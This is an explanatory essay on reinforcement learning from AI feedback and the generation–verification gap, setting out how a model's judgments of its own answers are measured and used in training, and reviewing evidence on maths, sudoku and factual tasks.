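# The generation–verification gap and whether AI self-feedback can improve a model beyond its own priors

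## How a model's own judgments are used to train it

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large corpus. It can then continue almost any document, but its answers to users may be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Developers therefore train it further in a second phase, called post-training, much of which relies on judgments about which of two answers is better.

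The judgments used to train models first came from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators mark the better of two answers, and the model learns from their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. But annotators are slow and cost money. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces them with a language model and keeps the rest of the procedure. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert links the wider move to model-written training data to the arrival of GPT-4-class models. He says earlier models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo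 were not reliable enough for the work.

The model being trained is the policy, and the model that judges is the labeler. The labeler can be much larger than the policy, have the same number of parameters (same-size RLAIF), or be the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights, that the policy starts from (same-checkpoint RLAIF). Same-checkpoint RLAIF is the puzzling case because no stronger model does the judging.

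### One round on one prompt

RLAIF goes back to Constitutional AI, a method developed by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic. It is named after its constitution, a short list of written principles for what the labeler should prefer. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) say they wrote their 16 principles about harmlessness in a fairly ad hoc way.

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. (Bai and colleagues use this request to illustrate an earlier stage of their method; the two answers and the probabilities below are hypothetical.) The policy writes two answers, which differ because it draws each token at random. Answer A recommends an app for cracking passwords, while answer B declines, explains that breaking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy, and suggests asking for the password.

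The labeler now receives a single prompt that begins with a few worked examples of the task to set the format. The prompt then gives the conversation, a principle drawn at random from the constitution, the two answers labeled (A) and (B), and the unfinished line "The answer is:". Under one of the principles, the labeler judges which response is less harmful and chooses what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

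The developers read off the probabilities that the labeler assigns to the two options as continuations of the prompt, and rescale them to add up to one. If this yields 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, those two numbers become the preference label for the pair. This soft label preserves the labeler's degree of confidence, which a bare "B" would lose. Lee and colleagues do much the same with the tokens "1" and "2". Because a labeler may favor an answer merely for its place in the list, they run every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and average the results.

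Both teams also tried letting the labeler reason in writing before it chooses. Once the labeler has picked a winner in its reasoning, its probabilities jump to nearly 0 or 100 per cent. Bai and colleagues eventually clamped them to between 40 and 60 per cent so that the policy would not learn to give extreme responses.

Then comes the update. One label on one pair does very little, and Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 of these comparisons. On such data developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score r(x, y). The standard training rule, which Liu and colleagues set out, assumes that the probability of preferring B to A depends only on the difference between their scores:

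P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A label of 0.8 therefore trains the reward model toward a score difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. After this training, the policy writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model is only a stand-in for what people actually want, though, and unrestrained optimisation against it tends to turn up answers that score well and read badly. So developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy π has to maximise

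(average of r(x, y)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from it, and τ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the policy starts by writing A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. If B scores ln 4 higher than A and τ = 1, the odds of B are multiplied by four, from 3:7 to 12:7, and the policy now writes B about 63 per cent of the time. With τ = 2 the odds only double, and B reaches about 46 per cent. An answer that started with a probability of exactly zero would stay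 at zero, however high its score.

Experiments on AI feedback also use several other training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a given set of answers and usually precedes the round above. Bai and colleagues produced their starting policy this way, using answers that a model had critiqued and revised under the constitution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same penalised objective but uses no reward model. It adjusts the policy on the labeled pairs themselves, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In rejection sampling, the policy writes many answers, and the developers fine-tune it on those that the labeler scores at or above a threshold. Lee and colleagues also tried a direct variant, in which the labeler rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. They reasoned that a reward model learns from the starting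 policy's answers and becomes outdated as the policy changes.

In all of these methods, the policy learns which answers are better only from the labeler. Preferences labeled by people trace back to a sample of people, while those labeled by a model trace back "to whichever artifact is doing the labelling" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). A model labeler has priors, meaning the knowledge, habits and value leanings it has before the round begins, as they show in what it writes by default.

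### The recycling objection

Suppose the labeler and the starting policy are the same model, and it wrote answer A but labels answer B as better. If it can reliably tell that B is better, why did it write A? And if it can't, how useful is its label for training?

Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, poses the problem in nearly this form for judgments about harm. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had already asked why a model that can correct its own answers would not simply give the correct one at the first attempt. On this view, AI feedback only returns to the policy the tendencies that the labeler already had, including its errors and biases. (A stricter version from information theory holds that no processing of a model's own outputs can add information to them.) The objection applies even to a labeler with excellent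 judgment, since that judgment should already have shown up in its writing.

The reply is that recognising a good answer may be easier than producing one.

If that is right, a model's judgments contain information that its average output lacks. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this difference as the generation–verification gap, the gain in average quality from using a labeler's scores to filter or reweight a model's outputs. RLHF already relies on people's ability to judge work they could not produce, just as many diners who cannot cook can tell that soup is burnt. But a network that writes and judges with the same weights may not have this advantage, or may have it for arithmetic but not for etiquette.

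The wifi example also shows that the word "knew" is imprecise. The policy could already write the good answer, B, but did so in only three draws out of ten. Whether raising that to six in ten counts as going beyond the labeler's priors depends on what "beyond" means, and the phrase can refer to at least three different claims.

### Three senses of exceeding the labeler's priors

The weakest claim is that J, the expected quality of a model's answers over some set of prompts, is higher after a round of training than before it. Song and colleagues list three conditions for this. The policy's answers must vary in quality, because otherwise the labeler has no better answers to select. The labeler's scores must track quality at least somewhat. And the update must reproduce the filtered or reweighted answers faithfully. None of this requires the policy to write anything it could not have written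 before. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the process sharpening, meaning that training moves probability towards outputs that the model already sometimes produces and scores highly.

The claim that the policy beats what the labeler itself would write is stronger than the claim that the policy improves on its own past. A small policy trained by a large labeler can easily improve a great deal and still fall well short of the labeler, in which case it has learned indirectly from a stronger model. This can also happen when the two are the same size. In the same-size experiment of Lee and colleagues, both models derived from the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google model family, but the labeler had general instruction training while the policy had been fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. The labeler's own summaries therefore differed from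 the policy's starting summaries, and Lee and colleagues do not count that experiment as strict self-improvement.

When the same checkpoint fills both roles, the labeler's writing matches the policy's earlier output only if the instructions match as well. In the round above, the labeler judged with a principle in its prompt, and the policy wrote without one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, points out that in the critique-and-revision stage of Constitutional AI, the model wrote its first answer without being told to avoid harm, and that telling it so would have been an easy way to improve that answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues describe the same flaw in some work on self-correction, where the feedback prompt included task requirements that the first prompt had left out. They also ask that a method that calls the model several times per question be compared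 with a baseline that uses the same number of calls. What the labeler would write therefore depends on its prompt and on how many attempts it gets. A demanding version of the comparison lets the labeler write with the constitution in its prompt, and perhaps pick the best of several attempts.

The strongest claim is that the policy gains knowledge or values that the labeler's weights do not contain. Huang, Block and colleagues say this is impossible for a model that trains only on its own judgments. They allow that a model may contain "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling seldom brings out, and that training can make this knowledge easy to reach. A policy could then correctly answer questions it used to get wrong without having learned any new facts. That may be all that matters to a user, but for the recycling objection it matters a good deal whether training added knowledge or only made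 existing knowledge easier to reach.

Real training rounds also usually include information from outside the model. The constitution itself comes from outside. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on what annotators' judgments are for, observes that the designers' principles are specific enough to encode at least some of the designers' preferences. Bai and colleagues note that their principles contain very few bits of information and deserve careful study for that reason. Their training also used 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, worked examples in the labeler's prompt, and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, since the AI labels covered only harmlessness. If such a policy ends up with leanings that its labeler did not show by default, they could come from any of these outside inputs or from the weights. Even with a principle that favours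 the "less harmful" answer, the labeler still determines what counts as harmful in the case of the neighbour's wifi.

Each of these claims needs separate evidence. Human raters' preference for a trained policy over its starting point is evidence about whether the policy beat its own earlier average. To learn whether it beat the labeler, experimenters need the labeler's own answers, written under the same principles. To show that the policy gained something the labeler lacked, they would need a test that the labeler fails under every reasonable prompt, and an account of everything else that went into the training.

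## What the generation–verification gap is and how it is measured

A round of self-training can fail because the labels are uninformative or because the policy learns poorly from good labels. The generation–verification gap concerns only the labels, so experimenters can measure it without any training. They have the policy write many answers to each prompt, have the labeler score them, and check whether the high-scoring answers are better than average.

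### The definition

Song and colleagues call the policy f and the labeler g. The true quality of an answer y to a prompt x is its utility, u(x, y). For a maths problem, u is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. J(f) is the policy's average quality:

J(f) = E_x E_y [u(x, y)],

where E stands for an average, first over the answers y that f writes to a prompt x, and then over the prompts of the task.

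The labeler doesn't know u. It supplies a score of its own, û_g(x, y), such as a mark from 1 to 10 or the probability it gives to the word "Correct". A weight function w turns each score into a weight of zero or more, and the weights then shift the policy's probabilities:

f[w(û_g)](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)).

The choice of w follows from the training method. For rejection sampling, w is 1 for answers that pass the cutoff and 0 for the rest. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting, it is the exponential factor from the wifi example. The gap is then

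gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

If the good answer in the wifi example counts as 1 and the bad one as 0, the gap there was 33 points.

Both terms contain the true quality u, so experimenters need an answer key to compute the gap, even though the labeler works without one. This is why most measurements come from maths problems, puzzles and quizzes. In their main experiments, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had the labeler score each answer once. They then subtracted the accuracy of all the answers from the accuracy of those that passed the filter.

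### A worked example

Suppose 40 per cent of a policy's answers are right, and the labeler accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the labeler accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 56 accepted answers, 32, or 57.1 per cent, are right. The gap is the difference between this and the original 40 per cent, which is 17.1 percentage points.

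More generally, let p be the share of right answers, a the acceptance rate for right answers and b the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Then

gap = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

As long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the sign of the gap depends only on a − b, the labeler's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Suppose the policy gets 40 of 100 answers right. A labeler that accepts 60 per cent of everything keeps 24 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 40 per cent and the gap is zero. If the labeler instead accepts 40 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, only 25 per cent of the accepted answers are right. The gap is then −15 points, and a policy trained on those answers will probably get worse.

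Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the same quantity "verifier gain". They derive it by imagining a model that keeps writing answers until the labeler accepts one. They tested the formula by running this procedure on 144 pairings of writer and labeler, with at most ten attempts per problem. It predicted the actual gains well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

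A policy's room for improvement limits the size of its gap. A policy that is right 99 per cent of the time can have a gap of at most one point, however good its labeler. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the distance to a perfect score. In the example, the policy had 60 points left to gain, so its gap of 17.1 points is a relative gap of 28.6 per cent.

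They do this division for each prompt separately and then average, which can give odd results. Suppose filtering raises accuracy on one question from 10 to 20 per cent and lowers it on another from 90 to 85. The average gap is +2.5 points. But the gain was a ninth of the available room and the loss was half of it, so the relative gap is about −19 per cent. A small Qwen-2 model shows a faint version of this on sudoku, with a gap of +0.04 points and a relative gap of −0.61 per cent. (Both are close enough to zero that nothing hangs on it.)

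### What the labeler has to be good at

The usual slogan is that verification is easier than generation. It suggests that the labeler must be better at judging than the policy is at writing, and the definition requires nothing of the sort. After reweighting, the average quality on a prompt is E[w·u]/E[w]. Subtracting the original average, E[u], gives

gap on one prompt = Cov(w, u) / E[w],

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. So the gap on a prompt is positive exactly when the labeler's weights correlate positively with quality among the answers that the policy writes to that prompt. In the worked example the covariance is 0.096 and the average weight is 0.56, which gives 17.1 points again.

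Suppose the same labeler judges a better policy, one that is right 90 per cent of the time. If it still accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, its verdicts are correct only 78 per cent of the time, which is less often than the policy's answers are. Yet 94.7 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. (The acceptance rates would probably change, since a strong policy's remaining errors tend to be subtle.) A labeler that accepted every answer from this policy would judge 90 per cent of them correctly, but its gap would be zero.

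Lu and colleagues observed something close to that second case. Across 21 models, those that solved more problems also judged answers more accurately. But the gain from judging their own answers was small and no larger for the stronger models, because those models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

The correlation has to hold within each prompt. A policy might be right 80 per cent of the time on an easy question and 20 per cent on a hard one, while a labeler accepts 90 per cent of answers to the easy question and 10 per cent of answers to the hard one, regardless of whether they are right. Across both questions, 74 per cent of accepted answers are right, compared with 50 per cent of all answers. This 24-point gain comes entirely from accepting more answers to the easy question, and the gap on each question is zero. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing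 models for assisting human evaluators*, compared answers to the same question for this reason.

Song and colleagues note in passing that a reliably wrong labeler can still be useful to someone with a small set of correctly labeled examples, who can use the examples to tune the weights, reversing them if necessary. But the developer is then supplying the missing information, because without those examples nobody would know that the scores needed reversing.

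### From a gap to a better policy

A positive covariance covers the first two of the three conditions for improvement, varied answers and informative scores. A policy that always picks its most probable next token fails at once, because it writes the same answer every time and the covariance is zero whatever the labeler does. For the third condition, a faithful update, let ε be the difference in average quality between the new policy and the reweighted one. Then

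J(new policy) − J(old policy) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε.

This follows from splitting the improvement into two steps. The gap is the improvement from the old policy to the reweighted one, and moving from the reweighted policy to the new one loses at most ε. With a gap of 17.1 points and an ε of 2 points, training raises accuracy by at least 15.1 points.

Training can also raise accuracy by more than the gap. This happened when Song and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered answers to grade-school maths problems, because the models also learned to put their final answers in the format the benchmark required. That improvement had nothing to do with judging answers, but someone who only compared accuracy before and after training would have attributed it to the labeler.

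The gap for a given pair of models also depends on the scoring method and the cutoff. For the Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, filtering by the probability of "Correct" gave a gap of 5.3 points, while filtering by a mark out of ten gave 2.8. Keeping only the answers that passed both filters gave 7.7. Marks out of ten were bunched at the top, and 10 was the most common mark for every model tested. Song and colleagues report their gaps at the cutoffs that worked best, which they could identify only because they had the answer key. Most models shared the same best cutoffs, so this probably inflates the results only a little, but a developer without a key might choose worse cutoffs.

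### Other measures with similar names

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complain in *The Future of Facts* that researchers write about "the" generation–verification gap in settings as different as factual recall, coding and aesthetic judgment. Researchers also measure the gap in different ways, and the same labeler can score very differently depending on the measure. The table applies four measures to the hypothetical labeler from the worked example, which accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones.

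| Measure | Policy right 40% of the time | Policy right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from filtering | +17.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Relative gap | 28.6% | 47.4% |
| Gain from choosing the better of two answers | +9.6 points | +3.6 points |
| Accuracy of verdicts minus accuracy of answers | +28 points | −12 points |

The last row takes the slogan literally, and its value has the wrong sign for the better policy. It also compares two numbers on different scales, since random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right on a balanced test but almost no sums. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict.

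The third row is an instance of best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and a selector keeps one. The table assumes a random choice when the labeler gives both answers the same verdict. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as positive when the selected answer is right more often than a single answer is. The maximum gain depends on n. If the policy is right 40 per cent of the time, a perfect selector gains only 24 points by choosing between two answers, while a perfect filter gains the full 60.

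A larger n can also turn a gain into a loss when the labeler's marks are informative overall but misleading at the very top. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the labeler gives 10 out of 10 to 5 right and 10 wrong answers, 8 to 30 right and 15 wrong, and 3 to the rest. Keeping everything marked 8 or higher yields 58 per cent right answers, and choosing the highest-marked of four yields 49 per cent. But the highest-marked of fifty is almost always an answer marked 10, and only a third of those are right, which is below the original 40 per cent.

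Shafayat and colleagues selected answers by majority vote, which picks the most common final answer without the model judging anything. If 40 per cent of the answers are right and the errors scatter, the vote will nearly always pick the right answer, but if 45 per cent share the same mistake, a large enough vote will nearly always pick that mistake instead. A positive gap of this kind shows that a model's errors are less consistent than its correct answers, and even a model that is very bad at telling good work from bad could have one.

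Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, asked each model to judge several of its own answers to a question and choose the best. They subtracted the score of a randomly picked answer from the score of the chosen one. In all but two comparisons, the difference was not significantly above zero. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the base version of Llama-3 8B scored lower when choosing (35.0 per cent) than when answering (38.6 per cent). Yet Song and colleagues measured a positive gap for the same model on the same benchmark when it reasoned in writing before scoring each answer. They sometimes found no gap when they used the model's probability of "Correct" as the score.

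The two results don't contradict each other, because the set-ups differ in several ways that could affect the outcome. Jiang and colleagues always kept exactly one answer, whereas Song and colleagues kept every answer that passed the filter. Jiang and colleagues also tried scoring the candidates one at a time and saw little change, so showing them side by side probably doesn't explain the difference. Their statistical test assumes no gap by default, so it can easily miss a small one. The base version of Llama-2 70B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K by choosing among candidates, with a p-value of 0.12, which is weak evidence either way. Jiang and colleagues say their finding does not undermine training on preference pairs, since ranking a clearly good answer above a clearly bad one is easier than finding the single best one.

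The source of the wrong answers matters at least as much. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates on trivia questions with correct answers to other questions, the same models were much more accurate at choosing an answer than at producing one, because the wrong options were now easy to spot.

Davidson and colleagues give a less extreme example. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80 per cent of the true ones and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones. If it were equally good at rejecting its own wrong answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50 to 87 per cent. But the experimenters supplied the false scores, and a model's own mistakes are likely to be the ones it finds most plausible. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues treat verification of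 a user's claims separately from verification of the model's own answers, and only the latter matters for self-training.

Saunders and colleagues separate a model's ability to detect flaws in an answer from its ability to explain them. They compare three quantities for a single model: the average quality of its answers (G, for generator), the quality of the answer it picks from two by estimating whether each contains flaws (D, for discriminator), and the quality of the answer it picks from two by comparing how serious its written criticisms of each are (C, for critique). The GD gap, D minus G, is the closest to the gap of Song and colleagues, and it was positive wherever the models could do the task at all. The CD gap, D minus C, is positive when a model can tell that an answer is poor but can't say why.

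That gap was positive for summarising texts and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about satisfying many clauses at once, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading-comprehension test. On the addition task, the model selected answers better by naming a wrong digit than by giving an overall verdict. However, a person or a program checked whether each criticism was valid, so the model could offer criticisms it was unsure of and have the bad ones rejected. The overall verdicts had no such check, though they also depended on outside help, because Saunders and colleagues had fine-tuned the models to judge, using labels from people for the summaries and from programs for the other tasks.

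## On which tasks models judge better than they generate

Song and colleagues gave their models no such training. They tested base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, partly because some developers already include a round of self-improvement in post-training. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from seven families released in 2023 and 2024 (three generations of Qwen, three of Llama, and Yi-1.5). Each model judged its own answers.

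The experimenters scored the answers in three ways. Multiple-choice scoring uses the probability the model assigns to "Correct" relative to "Incorrect". In chain-of-thought scoring, the model writes a justification of up to 50 words and then gives a verdict or a mark out of ten. In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance, so one answer in 32 remains after five rounds.

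The table gives the results for the four Qwen-2 models. Accuracies and relative gaps are in per cent, and gaps are in percentage points. GSM8K is the set of grade-school maths problems, and Natural Questions is a set of trivia questions. The maths and sudoku gaps come from chain-of-thought scoring, and the trivia gaps come from multiple-choice scoring.

| Parameters | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K gap | GSM8K relative gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
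|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

### Mathematics

On GSM8K, the three larger models gained between two and three points from their own judgments. The absolute gap does not grow steadily with size, but the relative gap does. A large model has fewer mistakes left to remove, and it removes a larger share of them. Song and colleagues report the same pattern in other families and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They conjecture that the relative gap rises linearly with the logarithm of the computation spent on pretraining. (They call the rise monotonic, and it very nearly is. With marks out of ten, the one exception on GSM8K is the Qwen-1.5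 model with 7 billion parameters, whose relative gap of 5.5 per cent is below the 6.9 per cent of the 4-billion model.)

The trend is less certain for post-trained models, the kind that people use. When the experimenters repeated the test on post-trained versions, the trend disappeared for Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. It held for Llama-2, but that curve is based on only three models.

Song and colleagues also conclude that the smallest models they tested, the two Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-2 7B, cannot improve themselves. They attribute this to weak reasoning and instruction following. Their results support the conclusion for chain-of-thought scoring, where all three models had gaps below one point. But with multiple-choice scoring, keeping each question's highest-scoring answers produced a gain of 3.4 points for the small Qwen-2 model and 2.2 points for Llama-2 7B. Although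 Llama-2 7B solved only 12 per cent of the problems, the probability it gave to a single word still helped somewhat to identify the right answers.

The scoring method can determine whether the gap is positive or negative. Qwen-1.5 14B solved 64 per cent of the GSM8K problems. Filtering its answers by the probability of "Correct" lowered that by up to 5.6 points, while filtering the same answers by a written verdict raised it by 1.8. Chain-of-thought scoring gave a positive gap for every medium-sized and large model on GSM8K. Tournament results varied more, from a gain of 7.8 points for Yi-1.5 9B, its best result with any method, to a loss of one point for Qwen-1.5 32B. Later rounds generally helped less than earlier ones because the remaining wrong answers were those the labeler had already misjudged.

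Scores from different methods correlate only weakly, so an answer that passes several filters is more likely to be right than one that passes a single filter. For Qwen-2 72B, each of three methods alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and requiring an answer to pass all three gave 3.7. Combining filters works only if each one helps on its own. For Qwen-1.5 14B, adding the written verdicts to the harmful multiple-choice filter barely reduced the damage.

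Song and colleagues then had models judge answers from smaller and larger models in the same family. For a given policy, the gap grew with the size of the labeler. For a given labeler, it shrank as the policy grew, since a stronger policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot. When one model does both jobs, these two effects oppose each other as the model grows, which may be why the absolute gap stays roughly flat. A small labeler can't be relied on to improve a larger policy, since the gap was not positive in some of these pairings.

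Grade-school maths is easy by current standards, and the evidence on research-level problems is less direct. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard problems, human annotators marked every step, and the models then judged their own steps. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the models must have caught some of their errors. But where fewer than half of the steps are right, a model that rejected every step would also score higher on judging than on writing, so the result is encouraging but does not establish a positive gap.

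### Sudoku

Sudoku should be an ideal case for the view that checking is easier than solving. A program can check a completed grid by reading each row, column and block once, so the work grows modestly with the size of the grid. But solving generalised sudoku, which allows grids of any size, is NP-hard, and the work required by every known method grows explosively in the worst cases. If this gap in formal difficulty were enough, every model should have gained more on sudoku than on arithmetic.

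Song and colleagues tested this on four-by-four puzzles, with the models reasoning in writing both to solve them and to check the answers. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 per cent, and filtering its answers by its own checks raised its accuracy to 25.8 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 1.7 to about 7 per cent, and Qwen-1.5 72B from 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. Almost all the other models gained nothing or got worse, and Llama-2 70B's accuracy fell to zero.

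Some of these failures are hard to interpret because the models solved so few puzzles. At 1 per cent accuracy, even the previous section's hypothetical labeler, which accepts right answers twice as often as wrong ones, would add only about one point. But Yi-1.5 34B solved 4.5 per cent, more than any other base model except Qwen-2 72B. The hypothetical labeler would have raised its accuracy by four points, while the model's own checking lowered it by nearly two.

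The theorem about sudoku does not rule this out. It concerns how the work grows as grids get larger, so it implies very little about puzzles of one small, fixed size. These grids were four-by-four, and only 288 completed grids of that size obey the rules, so a program could solve any such puzzle by going through the list.

The theorem also guarantees only that a quick checking procedure exists. A model still has to carry it out, one token at a time, from what it learned in training. A four-by-four grid has four rows, four columns and four blocks, and a checker has to get all twelve right to approve a correct grid. If it misreads one group in twenty, and the errors are independent, it will find fault with 46 per cent of correct grids. (Such a checker would still be useful, since it would reject most of the wrong grids as well. The models that gained nothing were presumably much worse than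 that.)

Song and colleagues suspect that training data explains the difference from GSM8K. Most models have probably been trained on many examples of people checking arithmetic, but far fewer have been trained on written checks of a sudoku. Smaller models would then have to work out how to check a sudoku without examples, and they lack the reasoning ability to do it. This explanation is plausible, but Song and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it.

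### Facts

Models don't have the same advantage when checking answers to factual questions. A model that never learned who won an election can't work out whether a proposed name is right. Song and colleagues therefore expected little improvement on Natural Questions, and none of the 21 models gained as much as one point. Llama-2 13B lost 2.3 points under one cutoff. This evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because they used only multiple-choice scoring, which had proved unreliable on GSM8K.

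Davidson and colleagues have since found that models do show a gap on facts, and that it depends on how often a model has met the fact. They invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, on ten paraphrases of each. Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could state them, so for a while a model could be well above chance at checking an answer that it almost never produced. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smallest Phi-4 model kept one throughout. Training on unrelated facts then reopened it, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

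The 2026 frontier models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 show the same pattern on real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked them about closing values of the S&P 500 index, which appear on many pages, basketball scores, which appear on fewer, and winning lottery numbers, which appear on hardly any. The models could both state and check the most widely covered facts and could do neither for the least covered. They were better at checking than at stating only for facts in between. A quiz that consists mostly of facts a model either knows well or does not know at all would therefore show almost no gap, which may be part of why Natural Questions showed none.

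The experimenters also supplied the wrong answers in these tests, and another of their experiments suggests that such answers may be easier to reject than a model's own. They asked models whether a song had held a given place in the American singles chart in a given week. Models rejected false claims less often when the song had held that place a week earlier or later than when it was a random song from the top ten. A model that partly remembers the chart will probably make the mistake of naming a song from an adjacent week.

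Updating a fact causes a similar problem. After training on a corrected version of an invented fact, models stated only the new answer but still accepted the old one too. They had not been trained on any text stating that the old answer was wrong. A model used as a labeler after such an update would approve outdated answers from any policy that still produced them.

There is some evidence that models judge their own factual answers better than they generate them. Jiang and colleagues had models choose among several of their own answers to questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 56.4 per cent for Llama-2 70B and from 67.1 to 69.2 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo, the only two statistically significant gains among the 14 models in the main comparison. But the prompt showed the candidate answers together, so a model could see which one it had given most often. Some of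 the gain may therefore have come from choosing the most common answer rather than from recognising the correct one.

### Contrary results from 2023 and 2024

People who doubt that models judge better than they write often cite *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries and common sense. The models wrote answers, which people rated, and separately tried to pick the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people did but was worse than people at picking the correct one.

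"The Generative AI Paradox" compares models with people. It hypothesizes that a person who writes as well as a model will understand the material considerably better. This can be true even of a model that judges better than it writes, if people have a still larger advantage in judging. In the paper's image tests, which used separate models to draw and to judge, the models that drew were less accurate than the models that judged. The paper still counted this result in favour of its hypothesis because people judged more accurately than the models did. The paradox is a reason not to assume that models have the human pattern of abilities, but it doesn't show that their judgments are too poor to train on.

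The paper's results on difficulty are stronger evidence against self-feedback. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19 per cent of the time when they contained subtle errors. People stayed accurate in both cases. The wrong summaries were not GPT-4's own attempts, but a policy that already writes decent summaries will mostly make subtle errors, which its labeler would have to catch.

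Jiang and colleagues compare choosing with answering in the same model. The 14 models in their main comparison date from 2023 and early 2024. On average, models scored about a point lower when choosing than when answering on both GSM8K and TriviaQA, and almost the same on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Results varied widely between models. The base version of Llama-2 7B fell from 37.1 to 20.2 per cent on TriviaQA, and Llama-2 70B-Chat fell from 42.5 to 36.6 per cent on GSM8K. Doubling or tripling the number of worked examples in the prompt roughly closed the gap on GSM8K for the smallest Llama-2 chat model, but did not help the 13-billion-parameter version.

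The losses mostly disappear among the four models that Jiang and colleagues name as the strongest (Llama-3 70B, its post-trained version, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo). Choosing helped in 11 of their 12 results on the three question sets. The gains were typically about one point, and only one was significant on its own, but so many gains in the same direction are unlikely to be luck. GPT-4-turbo, for instance, rose from 93.6 to 94.3 per cent on GSM8K, which removes about a tenth of its errors. On this reading, the study agrees with Song and colleagues more than its title suggests. Weak models of that period often judged their own answers poorly, while stronger ones judged slightly better than they generated.

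Two older models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, did much better. Choosing among their own answers raised their scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA by four to six points, a statistically significant gain. Both models learned mainly by filling in missing stretches of text, whereas nearly all current models learn by continuing it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-token training may favour writing over judging, but they warn that the Flan models also differ in their training data.

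### Whether good answerers are good judges

If a model judged answers only by solving the problem again and comparing, its judgments would be reliable on the questions it could answer and unreliable on the rest. Training a policy on its labels would then add little beyond training the policy on its answers.

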